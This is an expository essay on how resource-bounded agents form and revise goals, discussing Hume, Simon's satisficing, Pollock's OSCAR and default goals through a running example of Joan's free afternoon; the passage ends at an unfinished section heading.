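# How agents with limited resources form and revise goals

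## What goals are and why limits on computation matter

A goal is a partial description of a state of the world that an agent wants and plans to bring about. People, firms, many animals and some computer programs have goals. The oldest theories of rational action explain how an agent should pursue a goal it already has. They deal much less with where the goal came from, or with what the agent should do about the goal when it learns something that counts against it.

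A resource-bounded agent has too little time, memory and computing power to examine all its options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that every agent with a body is in this position. An agent that could compare every possible course of action would hardly need a goal to start from, since it could take the best one. A limited agent needs a starting point, and the philosopher John Pollock proposed that fast, automatic processes supply one, which the agent may then overrule by reasoning.

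A small case is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Joan finds, one Saturday, that she has the afternoon free.

### Desires, goals, plans and intentions

Joan wants to see the sea, visit her brother and watch a film. Each of these desires is a state that inclines her towards something and can supply her with a goal. Philosophers disagree about what such a state consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view is that it is a disposition to act, usually in ways she believes will bring about what she desires. Rival theories centre on pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention or reward-based learning. The broad definition above fits most of these theories well enough.

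Many desires never become goals. Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but cannot choose either, because choice concerns what one's own efforts could bring about. Joan may wish that it had not rained all week, but she cannot plan for that. She can plan to see the sea this afternoon. This goal is partial, since it leaves open which beach she visits, which bus she takes and what she does about lunch, but it must be definite enough to settle whether she has reached it. If a glimpse from the bus window would not count, then "see the sea" was shorthand for a more specific goal, such as walking along the shore before dark.

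A plan is a course of action that might bring the goal about, and it too is usually partial at first (catch the two o'clock bus, sort out the rest on arrival). An intention is a commitment to a plan, and this commitment persists and shapes later reasoning. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire plus some beliefs, and Hitchcock (2002) finds his argument convincing in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*. Once Joan intends to catch the two o'clock bus, she can rule out a haircut at half past one and tell her brother to meet her at the pier. A desire for the sea, however strong, would not justify either step. She may also still want to see the film without that desire affecting what she does.

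Joan wants to walk by the sea for its own sake and wants a bus ticket only as a means of getting there. Philosophers call the first kind of desire intrinsic and the second instrumental. A desire can be both, for example if Joan also wants to walk because she expects it to help her sleep. The distinction matters for goal revision, which means adding, dropping or replacing goals in response to new information. If the buses stop running, Joan no longer has a reason to want a ticket, but her desire to walk by the sea did not depend on the buses.

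### Reasoning about what to believe and what to do

Epistemic reasoning is about what to believe, such as whether the bus runs on Saturdays. Practical reasoning is about what to do, including which goals and plans to adopt. Joan needs both, but they are judged by different standards. Hitchcock argues that epistemic reasoning ends in something true or false, while practical reasoning ends in a decision, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false.

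Hitchcock argues that deciding to do something is different from believing one ought to do it, because a person can hold the belief and still decide against acting on it. Joan can think "I ought to visit my brother, but I won't" without contradicting herself, though she may be at fault in some other way.

### Ends already given

The simplest account of practical reasoning is the belief-desire model, which Hitchcock traces to Aristotle and, in its classic modern form, to David Hume. In this model, the agent starts with an end, asks what would bring it about, then asks what would bring *that* about, and continues until she reaches something she can do at once. For example, suppose Joan wants to see the sea. The bus goes there, the driver takes cards, and her card is in her coat, so she fetches her coat. When there are several means, Aristotle says the agent looks for the easiest and best, and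 if she reaches a step that is impossible, she gives up the search.

She does not deliberate about the end. Aristotle wrote, "We deliberate not about ends but about means," and gave the example of a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal.

Hume argued for the same structure in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). We discover causes and effects by reasoning about the world, but knowing that the bus goes to the sea moves Joan only if she already cares about the sea. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Hume added that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. Since reason produces no impulses, it can neither create a desire nor oppose one. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

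The model describes well how people find means to their ends, but it doesn't explain how they acquire those ends. This isn't a problem for instrumental desires, which people form by reasoning from ends they already have. The origin of intrinsic desires is much more contested. Some, such as the desire for pleasure or food, may be innate, but others, such as the desire to see a particular film, must be acquired. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that new intrinsic desires form by association. For example, a baby who is repeatedly fed after its mother appears would come to want her presence for its own sake. If that is right, some ends come from learning without deliberation.

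The model also offers little guidance on when an agent should give up an end. Aristotle's agent stops searching when he can find no means, but Aristotle allows wishes for the impossible, so the agent may well keep the wish. Hume did think that a desire based on a false belief disappears once the person learns the truth. He wrote that he would stop longing for a fruit as soon as someone convinced him that it did not taste good. This is a claim about how people actually work, and it could turn out to be false.

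The case is harder when Joan has no false beliefs. Suppose that the bus is running, the sea is just as she imagines it, and she also knows that she would have a much better time at her brother's. Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good, so on his account it is not contrary to reason for Joan to go to the sea. Many readers will find this very odd. Aristotle's account has less of a problem here than the doctor example suggests, because he also describes practical wisdom, which includes deliberating well about what makes for a good life in general. A person with that wisdom could ask whether to be a doctor at all. But in these passages he says little about how such a person would come to drop an end she already holds.

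People often drop and replace goals. *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason, 2016) gives everyday examples. A man who hates lifts goes to see his stockbroker, discovers that the office is on the 22nd floor, and reconsiders his plan. A woman working in her garden sees smoke coming from her window and runs for help. She did not arrive at this new goal by looking for ways to improve her garden.

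### The cost of comparing everything

There is a natural suggestion for filling the gap: let the agent work out how good each course of action would be, and let her goals fall out of that. The usual measure is expected value, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, with each value multiplied by its probability. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *s*,

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × V(*s*).

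Suppose a dry afternoon by the sea is worth 10 to Joan and a wet one −5, and the chance of staying dry is 70 per cent. The trip then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. If the film is certain to be worth 6 to her, she should see the film. If the forecast improves to 80 per cent, the expected value of the trip rises to 7 and she should go to the sea. Her choice changes because her belief about the weather has changed, even though she values each outcome the same as before.

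This calculation included only two options. If the afternoon is divided into five hours and she could do any of twenty things in each, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible afternoons, even without accounting for the weather. Thomason counts more than 400,000 combinations in a moderately sized restaurant menu and wine list. He also notes that economists tend to assume the decision problem has already been framed, though framing it, which here meant coming up with the sea and a film as the options, takes reasoning too.

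Keeping one's beliefs in order is no cheaper. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs who wants to check that they are all consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the number of items to check at about 1.4 × 10⁴² and the time needed at 20 billion years on a very fast supercomputer. (It calls these items pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The large figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.)

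Thinking also uses resources. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π (quoted in Wheeler 2024, *Bounded Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The standard theory requires her to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the resources used in thinking, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

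### Good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made these limits the starting point of a theory now known as bounded rationality. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) noted that the classical theory requires an agent to assign a definite value to every outcome, rank all the outcomes, and attach probabilities to them. He found a "complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these computations in situations of any real complexity.

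Simon's alternative to finding the best option was satisficing, which means searching through options one at a time and stopping at the first that is good enough. The agent has an aspiration level, a standard that an option must meet. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000 (in 1955 prices) and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried a similar idea on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

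A seller often has to take or refuse each offer before seeing the next, which was Simon's answer to the objection that a rational seller would hold out for $25,000 rather than take $16,000. He also worked out that an ideal seller would refuse any offer below the amount she can expect to get by waiting. Suppose that each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $14,000, $15,000, $16,000 or $17,000, and that she must sell by tomorrow. She can expect $15,500 on average if she waits, so today she should take $16,000 or more. If she had two more days instead, she could expect $16,000 by waiting, so her minimum would rise to that amount.

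The calculation is easy only because the seller in the example knows the odds. In general she would need the probabilities of the offers on every remaining day, which a real seller lacks. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. The economist George Stigler later tried to treat search itself as maximization, with the agent searching until the cost of looking further equals the likely gain. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon objected that the agent would then have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complex for her. His objection seems right for unfamiliar choices. For familiar ones, adjusting and maximizing may give similar results, and Simon himself allowed that adjustable aspiration levels might in the long run match optimal choice.

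Satisficing revises the aspiration level but not the goal. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. After an hour of bad reviews, Joan may settle for a film that is merely all right, but she is still looking for a film. She can't find out by adjusting her aspiration level whether she should have been looking for a film at all.

Simon argued that agents who cannot connect a broad aim to their actions replace it with a narrower one whose success they can observe. He came across this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two officials who agreed on the purpose of the city's playgrounds fought constantly over how to split the money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space to maintain, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance. Neither could calculate what an extra dollar would do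 for the shared aim, so each judged by his own substitute. Simon and a colleague later found that executives reading the same business case mostly picked out problems from their own line of work. The evidence is thin, consisting of one field study and one set of answers about a written case, but it suggests that a limited agent's working goals depend heavily on what it happens to know.

### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

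Limited agents also save effort by jumping to conclusions. For example, Joan concludes that the museum on the seafront is open because today is Saturday and museums usually open on Saturdays. When she sees an online notice announcing repairs, she withdraws the conclusion but keeps both premises, which are still true.

In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. *Non-monotonic Logic* (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys logics in which it can. A default is a conclusion that stands unless the agent finds a reason against it. Defaults let an agent do much less reasoning. Joan, for example, can believe that a museum is open without first ruling out strikes, floods and private parties. But she will sometimes be wrong, and she has to spot the notice saying that the museum is closed. A goal can also be a default, adopted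 without argument and kept until the agent finds a reason against it.

### Three questions about goals

Joan's example raises three questions. The first is why she thought of the sea, rather than the allotment or nothing at all. This is a factual question about where goals come from. The second is how her beliefs *should* change her goals once she has learned about the rain or remembered how much she enjoys her brother's company. This is a question about standards. The third is how far real agents do what they should, and answering it requires both a standard and a record of what agents actually do.

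The standard for judging decisions need not also be good advice for making them. Wheeler illustrates this with arithmetic, where the formal axioms determine which sums are correct but would not work as a lesson plan for children. Similarly, expected value might be the right measure of how well Joan's afternoons go over a year, while the best advice for her is to choose the first decent film she finds.

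Researchers disagree about whether limits on computation should change the standard of rationality. Some keep the ideal standard and conclude that people fall short of it. As Simon noted, the economist Gary Becker counted any departure from maximizing as irrational, which makes satisficing irrational by definition. Others lower the standard to one that an agent with a finite brain could meet. The same behaviour can therefore count as irrational in one study and rational in another, so anyone who claims that people revise their goals badly needs to state which standard they are using.

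Experiments on how options come to mind help explain how agents generate possible goals. Working artificial agents also help, by showing whether a suggested mechanism can generate them. Philosophical argument, formal models and simulations help establish how beliefs should change goals. Laboratory experiments and field studies of people and animals help show how far real agents do what they should.

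## The argument that a limited agent needs goals proposed by default

From the mid-1980s, John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, developed a computer program called OSCAR to be the reasoning part of an artificial agent. Hitchcock (1999) begins *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* by observing that Pollock "is trying to build a person". Pollock meant this more or less literally. He believed that a system would have thoughts and feelings in much the way people do if it perceived its surroundings, liked or disliked its situation, and planned and acted to improve it.

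Philosophers usually study rationality by proposing a principle and checking it against their intuitions about examples. Pollock used this method too in *Rational Cognition*, but he thought that intuitions could not explain why a rational agent should work one way rather than another. He therefore also treated rationality as the solution to a design problem, asking how one would design such an agent. Programming his theories helped him find their mistakes, since they almost never worked as expected the first time he ran them.

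How good a design is depends on its purpose, and designers have different purposes. Evolution favours agents that spread their genes, whereas the maker of a kamikaze robot doesn't want it to survive. But Pollock noticed that the robot would benefit from many of the same abilities as an animal, such as planning far ahead and drawing conclusions it can later withdraw. He concluded that one can judge much of an agent's design before settling what the agent is for.

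The agents Pollock had in mind all go through what he called the doxastic-conative loop (doxastic means "to do with belief" and conative "to do with wanting or striving"). The agent forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as it believes it to be, plans how to make the world more to its liking, and acts. Its action changes the world, so it forms new beliefs and starts again. Simpler creatures carry out only some of these steps. Hitchcock describes Pollock's scale of agents, which runs from those that only react, through those that acquire new reflexes by conditioning and those that form beliefs, to those that plan, which are the only ones that need goals.

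The program Pollock describes in *OSCAR* keeps a list of mental tasks in order of priority. It takes the top one, deals with it and returns for the next, in a loop that never ends. It alternates between planning and epistemic reasoning, and some goals come from gaps in what the agent knows. For example, an agent planning to make a peanut butter sandwich may realise that it doesn't know where the peanut butter is. It then forms the goal of finding out, which may need a plan of its own, such as looking in the cupboard.

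Parts of OSCAR worked well. On 212 logic problems, it ran on average 40 times faster than Otter, a leading theorem-proving program. Pollock also built a working planner inside it, though he called the planner "not particularly impressive". He described the whole architecture as the skeleton of an agent that still needed senses and limbs, and he was still designing the part that would weigh plans by their probabilities and values. The speed test is good evidence for OSCAR's logic, but it doesn't test whether default goals help an agent act well. Pollock's case for goals rests on the number of situations an agent would otherwise have to search through, and his case for how it stores values rests on the number it would have to remember.

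### Too many situations to plan for

In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock starts with a planner that has no goals, the Markov decision planner. It has a list of every possible state of the world, a value for each state, and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. From these it computes a policy, which specifies the best action in every state. It doesn't need goals, because the values of whole states already determine what it should do.

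No agent could list the best action for every state of the world, because there are too many states. Suppose that only 300 facts matter to the agent, and that each is either true or false. Each fact doubles the number of states, so there are 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Pollock takes the number of elementary particles in the universe to be 10⁷⁸, and he thought that 300 facts were far too few for real life.

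The agent could evaluate plans one at a time instead of seeking a complete policy, but it would still need a way to choose which plans to evaluate. Most of Joan's 3.2 million possible afternoons are useless, such as the one in which she spends all five hours waiting at the bus stop.

Pollock has the agent pick out features of the world that it can change and whose change tends to make the whole situation better or worse. Being by the sea is such a feature for Joan. She makes it her goal and works backward from it to the bus, and from the bus to the card in her coat. If there are three ways to achieve each step, going back five steps gives 243 chains of actions to consider instead of 3.2 million. *Goal-Driven Cognition*, which presents a computational model of brain areas involved in motivation, also relies on the claim that reasoning backward from goals is more tractable than projecting actions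 forward. How much this reduces the search depends on the problem. A chess player can't usefully work back from checkmate to the opening, because there are too many possible checkmates.

An agent that starts from a valuable goal and finds a plan that will probably achieve it can also presume that the plan is worthwhile, until it finds drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock has the agent calculate a plan's value by multiplying the value of the goal by the probability of success and subtracting a number for the plan's expected drawbacks. Suppose a walk by the sea is worth 10 to Joan, her plan has an 80 per cent chance of working, and the fare and effort count for 3 against it. The plan is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. If she then learns that she would have to take a taxi home, which counts for another 7 against the plan, its value falls to −2 and she should not adopt it.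 The walk is still worth 10, so she should look for another plan before giving up the goal.

A good plan can also become a bad one because of a goal the agent acquires later. Pollock imagines someone who plans to visit a friend and then needs to run an errand. The errand is worth 9, an unhurried visit is worth 6, and a rushed visit after the errand is worth −1. Doing both is worth 8, which is less than doing the errand alone, so the agent should add the errand and withdraw the visit. Pollock concludes that agents should evaluate changes to their whole set of plans, where one change may add some plans and drop others.

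This could go on forever, since a better set of plans might always exist. Pollock therefore has the agent adopt good plans provisionally and replace them if it finds better ones. This is close to Simon's satisficing, but with more room for second thoughts, since Simon's seller can't take the house back. (OSCAR belongs to a family of designs that have beliefs, desires and intentions, and Bratman argued that intentions are useful partly because they limit how much an agent reconsiders.)

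### Too many combinations to rank

To compare plans, an agent must store information about how much it values their outcomes. Economists often describe a person's values with a preference ranking, which orders outcomes from best to worst. People can usually tell which of two things they prefer, but they can't tell by introspection what number represents how much they value each. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed how to derive numerical values from a ranking that includes certain wagers and satisfies some conditions. Pollock accepts this result but argues that no agent could store the ranking.

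The 300 true-or-false facts give 600 simple features, such as "it is raining" and "it is not raining". If Joan cares about 30 of these features and is indifferent to the rest, she can save space by leaving out combinations that differ only in neutral features. For example, if she doesn't care what day it is, ice cream on a Tuesday ranks wherever ice cream does. But she can't leave out combinations of features she cares about. If ice cream is third on her list and sunshine is seventh, she can't work out from this where to put ice cream in the sunshine.

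Some of the figures *Evaluative Cognition* gives for this argument are wrong. Thirty features, each present or absent, make 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Pollock gives 2⁶⁰, which would fit if Joan cared about both the truth and the falsity of 30 facts, making 60 features. But that count includes impossible combinations, in which it is both raining and not raining. If each fact can be true, false or left unspecified, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. Pollock also says that 2⁶⁰ is about 8 × 10¹⁹, but it is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

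The correction weakens this step of his argument. Pollock compares his figure with an estimate that human memory holds about a billion bits, and says that the ranking is many orders of magnitude too large. Recording an arbitrary ranking of 1.07 billion items would take roughly 30 billion bits. That is only 30 times the estimate, which is not a very convincing refutation because estimates of memory are rough. But Pollock thinks that people care about at least 150 simple features, which would give 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, items to rank. (He gives 2³⁰⁰, again counting two features per fact.) No brain could store that many items, so his conclusion still holds.

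Numerical values take up much less room because the agent can add them. Pollock calls this saving "the difference between the trivial and the impossible". The agent stores a value for each simple feature and assumes by default that a combination is worth the sum of its parts. An agent that cares about 150 features then needs only 150 entries, plus some exceptions.

His example of an exception is eating vanilla ice cream after a dill pickle. Suppose Joan's database of values contains these entries:

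| Feature or combination | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Vanilla ice cream | 10 |
| Dill pickle | 3 |
| Sunshine | 2 |
| Espresso | 2 |
| Dill pickle, then ice cream | 4 |
| Ice cream with espresso | 14 |

Joan has no entry for ice cream in the sunshine, so she adds 10 for the ice cream and 2 for the sunshine to get 12. The colour of the bowl has no entry either, so it adds nothing. A pickle followed by ice cream would come to 13, but she has learned that the combination is unpleasant and has stored a value of 4 for it, which overrides the sum. In the sunshine, the combination comes to 6. Since the pickle alone is worth 3, eating ice cream after it adds only 1.

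If someone offers her a pickle, then ice cream with espresso, two stored combinations apply. Both include the ice cream, so she adds their values, 4 and 14, and subtracts 10 to avoid counting it twice. The result, 8, is also a default. If she tried all three and hated them, she would store a new value for that combination.

Pollock uses an example about a pickle to explain why an agent must evaluate plans as well as goals. A playful friend offers Joan ice cream on condition that she eats a pickle first. Ice cream is a good goal, and accepting the offer would achieve it. But she would end up with something worth 4 rather than 10, and she would lose very little by having the pickle without the ice cream, if she could.

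The database is compact only if features usually contribute their value independently. If most combinations were like pickles and ice cream, Joan would need to store nearly as many entries as before. Pollock defends the assumption by comparing it to how we reason about causes. If one thing usually causes another, we assume that it will still do so when we add a third thing, unless we have a reason to think otherwise. The assumption seems reasonable for sunshine and ice cream, but it is less reasonable for things that satisfy the same need, such as two lunches. Pollock can deal with some of these cases because he allows an entry to be a formula instead of a fixed number, as in his example of an ice cream that is worth much less on the moon than in his hand.

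Another worry is that people don't seem to have such numbers. Pollock replies that they may have something that works like numbers. We can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and can draw a shape whose area is roughly the average of three irregular shapes. He suggests we compare values similarly when we like one thing a little or a lot better than another. Hitchcock's two papers give this mixed support. He was surprised to find that the people he asked could easily rate how good they felt from 1 to 10, but he later doubted whether the complicated assumptions Pollock needed to turn such comparisons into a proper scale were justified.

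### Fast modules that propose goals

Goals are supposed to save an agent from comparing every option, but finding a goal worth having may itself require comparing many possible goals.

Pollock's answer involves quick-and-inflexible modules, which are special-purpose processes that work only while their built-in assumptions hold. His usual example is catching a baseball. A fielder predicts where the ball will land much faster than anyone could calculate its path. Pollock suggests the module is fast partly because it has a built-in assumption that nothing is in the way. If the ball is going to hit a tree, the fielder has to wait and see where it goes next.

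Some modules produce beliefs, and others produce emotions, likings or desires. Pollock uses the term "optative disposition" for a tendency to form a certain desire in certain circumstances. People have built-in dispositions to want to relieve hunger, avoid pain and pursue pleasure.

Suppose that Joan has not eaten since breakfast. The state of her body makes her hungry, and her hunger produces a desire to eat. She adopts eating as a goal by default, without first checking whether it is a good one. She begins to plan, which raises questions such as whether the kiosk on the pier is open. If she has time, she can also reason about the goal itself. She may remember that her brother is cooking her a large lunch in half an hour and that she will enjoy it more if she waits, which is a reason not to eat now. A goal is suitable, roughly, if the agent can expect to like the situation it leads to. Hitchcock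 explains that Pollock's fully rational agent would lose the desire for a goal it judged unsuitable, and would come to desire a goal it judged suitable even if no module had proposed it. Pollock thought that humans were not fully rational in either respect.

One reason to give an agent default goals is speed. Hitchcock points out that someone who had to think about what to do after touching something very hot would be severely burned before reaching a conclusion. Another reason is that an agent needs experience of the world to work out which goals are good, and it has to survive while it gets that experience. A baby who wanted milk only after establishing that milk was good for it would starve. Pollock says that a child quickly learns that candle flames hurt, but that without adults to protect it, it would not live long enough to learn everything it needs to know. Built-in goals alone are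 therefore not enough for a human infant.

Hunger and pain are the obvious built-in cases partly because they, like thirst and fatigue, can affect an agent that has no concepts at all. Pollock argues that a designer could not make an agent value democracy from the start without giving it the concept of democracy, which would require a lot of knowledge about the world. Some very simple concepts might also be innate. A field mouse can be born afraid of a certain shape of shadow, but probably not of hawks. Pollock is discussing likes and dislikes here, but the same limits should apply to desires.

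An agent with only these dispositions would want very little, and Pollock thinks conditioning supplies the rest. If Joan has often had a good lunch at a café with a striped awning, seeing the awning may come to make her want to go in. A desire for democracy would need a much longer chain of associations leading back to food, warmth or pain. Pollock admits that conditioning is a "rather crude mechanism", but he argues for it by elimination. Reasoning operates on concepts, he says, so it could not have created the first links between bodily states and beliefs. This is a decent argument that something other than reasoning must start the process, but a much weaker one that conditioning accounts for most of what adults want.

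Goals can also come from other people, as many begin as requests, orders or recommendations. Joan may have thought of the sea because her brother mentioned it on the phone. Hitchcock objects that Pollock's agent cannot receive verbal input from other agents, let alone discuss anything with them. A module that adopts other people's suggestions by default would fit easily into Pollock's design, but he would then need to explain whose suggestions it should accept.

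Pollock pictures an agent as a bundle of modules with reasoning on top. On a lecture slide headed *Rational Agents*, he says that reasoning handles cases no module covers, and that it monitors the modules and overrides them when necessary. How well this works depends on what information reasoning can access. *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* suggests that a single practical reasoning system could receive desires about any subject but consult only a restricted database when dealing with them. If human reasoning works this way, Joan could know about her brother's lunch and still buy a sandwich at the kiosk because she didn't think of the lunch in time.

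### Three kinds of desire

Pollock distinguished three kinds of desire by their role in planning. A primitive desire supplies a goal and starts the agent planning. Joan's desire to walk by the sea is primitive, and it would still be primitive if she had reached it by reasoning about what she would enjoy. An instrumental desire comes from a plan she has adopted but not yet filled in. Once she has decided to take the bus, she wants a ticket and starts to plan how to get one. A present-tense action desire is a desire to do something now, such as stand up and fetch her coat. Pollock included this kind because plans rarely specify exactly when to do each step. Joan's plan to leave "after lunch", for example, doesn't specify the moment when she should get up.

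The distinction between primitive and instrumental desires differs slightly from the one between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. Someone may long to travel abroad without having any plan that requires it, which makes the desire primitive. But Pollock thinks the value of foreign travel lies in what it tends to bring about, such as beautiful sights and interesting food. A person can be wrong about those effects, so a desire that starts the planning can still rest on a mistake.

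When present-tense action desires conflict, Pollock's agent acts on the strongest. This is sensible only if the strength of a desire reflects how good it would be to act on it. Hitchcock explains that when a desire comes from a plan, Pollock makes its strength depend on the expected value of the rest of the plan. Suppose the walk is certain to happen if Joan sets out, and is worth 10 to her, while buying the ticket lowers the plan's value by 3 and the journey lowers it by 2. The rest of the plan is worth 5 before she buys the ticket and 8 afterwards. She should be more eager to continue once she has the ticket, but only because she no longer has to buy it, not because she has already spent money on it.

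Desires that come from hunger or thirst are more of a problem, because nothing guarantees that their strength matches their value. Hitchcock gives the example of someone who has to ration what they have to drink in order to survive. This person may have a fierce desire to drink now and only a weak desire to wait, and acting on the stronger desire could be fatal. Pollock seems to assume that a fully rational agent's reasoning would remove the desire to drink. Hitchcock replies that it would also be rational to keep the desire and override it.

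Hitchcock's version seems better, at least for people. Thirst is useful even when a person shouldn't drink yet, because it reminds them that they need water. The choice of version also affects how often people count as irrational. A thirsty sailor who leaves the last bottle alone but can't stop wanting it is irrational by Pollock's standard but not by Hitchcock's.

### Simplifying without goals

The search argument shows that no agent can store a separate instruction for each of 2³⁰⁰ states, but a policy doesn't have to list states one by one. The rule "Take an umbrella if it is raining" covers half of them in seven words. An agent can also learn to estimate the value of states from their features, even for states it has never seen, and use those estimates to choose among the actions available now.

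AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, does this in chess. By playing against itself, it learned to estimate how good a position is and which moves are worth considering, and it uses these estimates to search a small number of promising continuations. There are more than 10⁴⁰ chess positions, so it could not store a list of them all. Its designers also did not give it intermediate goals, such as capturing the queen, yet it plays much better than any human.

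AlphaZero has a goal in the sense that it plays to win, and winning is a partial description of how the board could be. But the program never chooses or changes this goal, and it doesn't work backward from it to find its moves. Its learned estimates direct the search towards plans worth considering, which is the role Pollock assigned to goals. The search argument therefore establishes only that a limited agent needs some way to simplify its problem, which may not require goals.

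Pollock's case is stronger when the agent faces something new. AlphaZero learned from millions of games with the same rules, but Joan lives through this afternoon only once. If her brother calls to say he has locked himself out, she can adopt the goal of getting him a key and work backward from it without having practised, using what she knows about keys, neighbours and buses. Goals let an agent apply general knowledge to problems it has little direct experience of, and people face many such problems.

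Learned estimates also resemble Pollock's modules in that they are fast, work without explicit reasoning, and can fail badly in circumstances unlike those the agent learned them in. An agent that relies on them would still benefit from being able to stop and think. So even if Pollock was wrong that goals are indispensable, his argument for fast default guidance that reasoning can correct holds up quite well.

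The storage argument has a similar weakness. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, asks whether the basic states behind our choices are desires, each of which concerns one thing, or preferences, each of which compares things. He argues that computational efficiency does not settle the question in favour of desires. Preferences could be compact. Suppose Joan ranks her 30 features by importance and compares any two afternoons by the most important feature on which they differ. She can then order all 1.07 billion combinations by storing a list of 30 items, with no numbers.

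This rule is too crude for most purposes. If sunshine comes first on the list, Joan would choose a sunny afternoon with a toothache over a cloudy one with everything else she enjoys. The rule also gives her no way to decide whether a 70 per cent chance of sunshine is worth the bus fare, and numbers are most useful for decisions of this kind. But it does show that a list of every combination and a database of numerical values aren't the only options. Pollock would need to show that any compact system of preferences good enough for real decisions amounts to a system of numbers, and his argument about size doesn't show this.

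Schulz's objection does little to weaken the idea of default goals. Pollock says that an agent can select goals without a numerical scale, because it only needs to know that a goal has positive value. It needs numbers when it compares plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Hunger could therefore still prompt an agent built entirely on preferences to consider eating as a goal, provided the agent preferred eating to staying hungry.

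### From a good design to human minds

Pollock first set out the design argument in *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993), where he claimed that much of the structure of rationality provides the only apparent solutions to the problems of designing a rational agent. But a solution can be the only apparent one because nobody has thought of the others yet. Programs that learn to estimate values have since become far more capable, so goals now look less inevitable.

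A working program would establish more than an argument of this kind, because it would prove that the design is possible. Pollock thought it could also provide some evidence about people. It is hard to build anything that performs sophisticated mental tasks, so if we already have reason to think that people work in roughly a certain way, getting a precise version of that design to run should make us more confident that they do. This seems right, but the inference requires both the independent reason and a working program. OSCAR, as Pollock described it, could reason about plans, but it was not a complete agent that acquired goals from its own needs and was affected by the results of its actions.

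Human minds may also contain features that no sensible designer would choose. Hitchcock mentions the appendix and male nipples and wonders whether our ways of reasoning include anything similar. An optative disposition such as hunger could be a good solution to the problem of limited computation, or it could be left over from ancestors who did no reasoning at all, and it could be the same in either case.

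Pollock accepts that even a good design leaves many details open. People naturally reason from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "it rained" to "the grass is wet". They find it less natural, at first, to infer from dry grass that it did not rain. An agent that found both equally natural would be no less rational. Similarly, the design argument gives us some reason to expect that people have a fast source of goals, but it doesn't establish which desires are innate, how many goals come to mind at once, or how often people stop to question them.

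A failure is also hard to interpret. Pollock compares the rules of rationality to those of grammar. Fluent speakers often leave sentences unfinished or make mistakes, but they know the rules, because they can recognise the mistakes on reflection. He likewise holds that people who reason badly and then see what they did wrong know how to reason well. Suppose that Joan still wants the sandwich after remembering her brother's lunch. She may have no rule against wanting it, or she may have the rule and be failing to follow it, and observing her desire can't settle which. One could ask her whether the desire seems mistaken, but her answer might only reflect what her parents told her about eating before meals.

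## How reasoning should create and remove desires

Pollock's rule for revising goals, set out in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), is that judging a goal unsuitable should extinguish the desire for it, and judging a goal suitable should create a desire for it. Hitchcock reports that Pollock also remarked there that humans are not fully rational in either respect. They go on wanting some things they know they would be better off without, and they feel no desire for others they know they would enjoy.

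Hume would have accepted that reasoning can remove a desire that depends on a false belief, since he expected to stop longing for a fruit once he learned that it tasted bad. But an addict may crave a drug without having any false beliefs about it. Hitchcock points out that addicts often recognise that they would be better off without their craving, and he considers it a great strength of Pollock's theory that it lets reasoning count against such a desire. Pollock therefore needed a standard for judging desires that was not itself a desire.

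### The traveller's mistakes

Pollock's main example is a woman who longs to travel abroad because she thinks she would enjoy it. When she goes, she finds the flights boring, hates the food, and is frightened to be among strangers whose language she doesn't speak. She soon loses her desire to travel. Pollock thinks we would call her irrational if she didn't.

A woman who wanted to take a trip made two mistakes when she imagined it. She didn't think of the long flights in cramped seats or the days of jet lag. She did know that she would be eating the food, but she wrongly expected to like it. A guidebook could have warned her about jet lag, but she may have had to taste the food to find out that she hated it. So an agent can correct some desires by thinking harder, but needs experience to correct others.

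The mistake about the food shows that desiring something is different from liking it. Pollock calls liking a kind of situation "feature-liking", and gives the example of his liking for eating Greek food. A desire works rather like a prediction that one will like the thing once one has it, and it can be criticized in the same way as a bad prediction.

Feature-likings can be wrong too. Pollock imagines that the woman travels for years, never enjoys it, and doesn't notice. If someone asks whether she likes foreign travel, she says yes, and in one sense she is right, because she has a favourable attitude towards it. But travelling doesn't tend to make her enjoy herself, and she can be as ignorant of this causal fact as of any other. Once she realises it, she should treat travel as something bad for her and her liking for it as an error.

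### A feeling without an object

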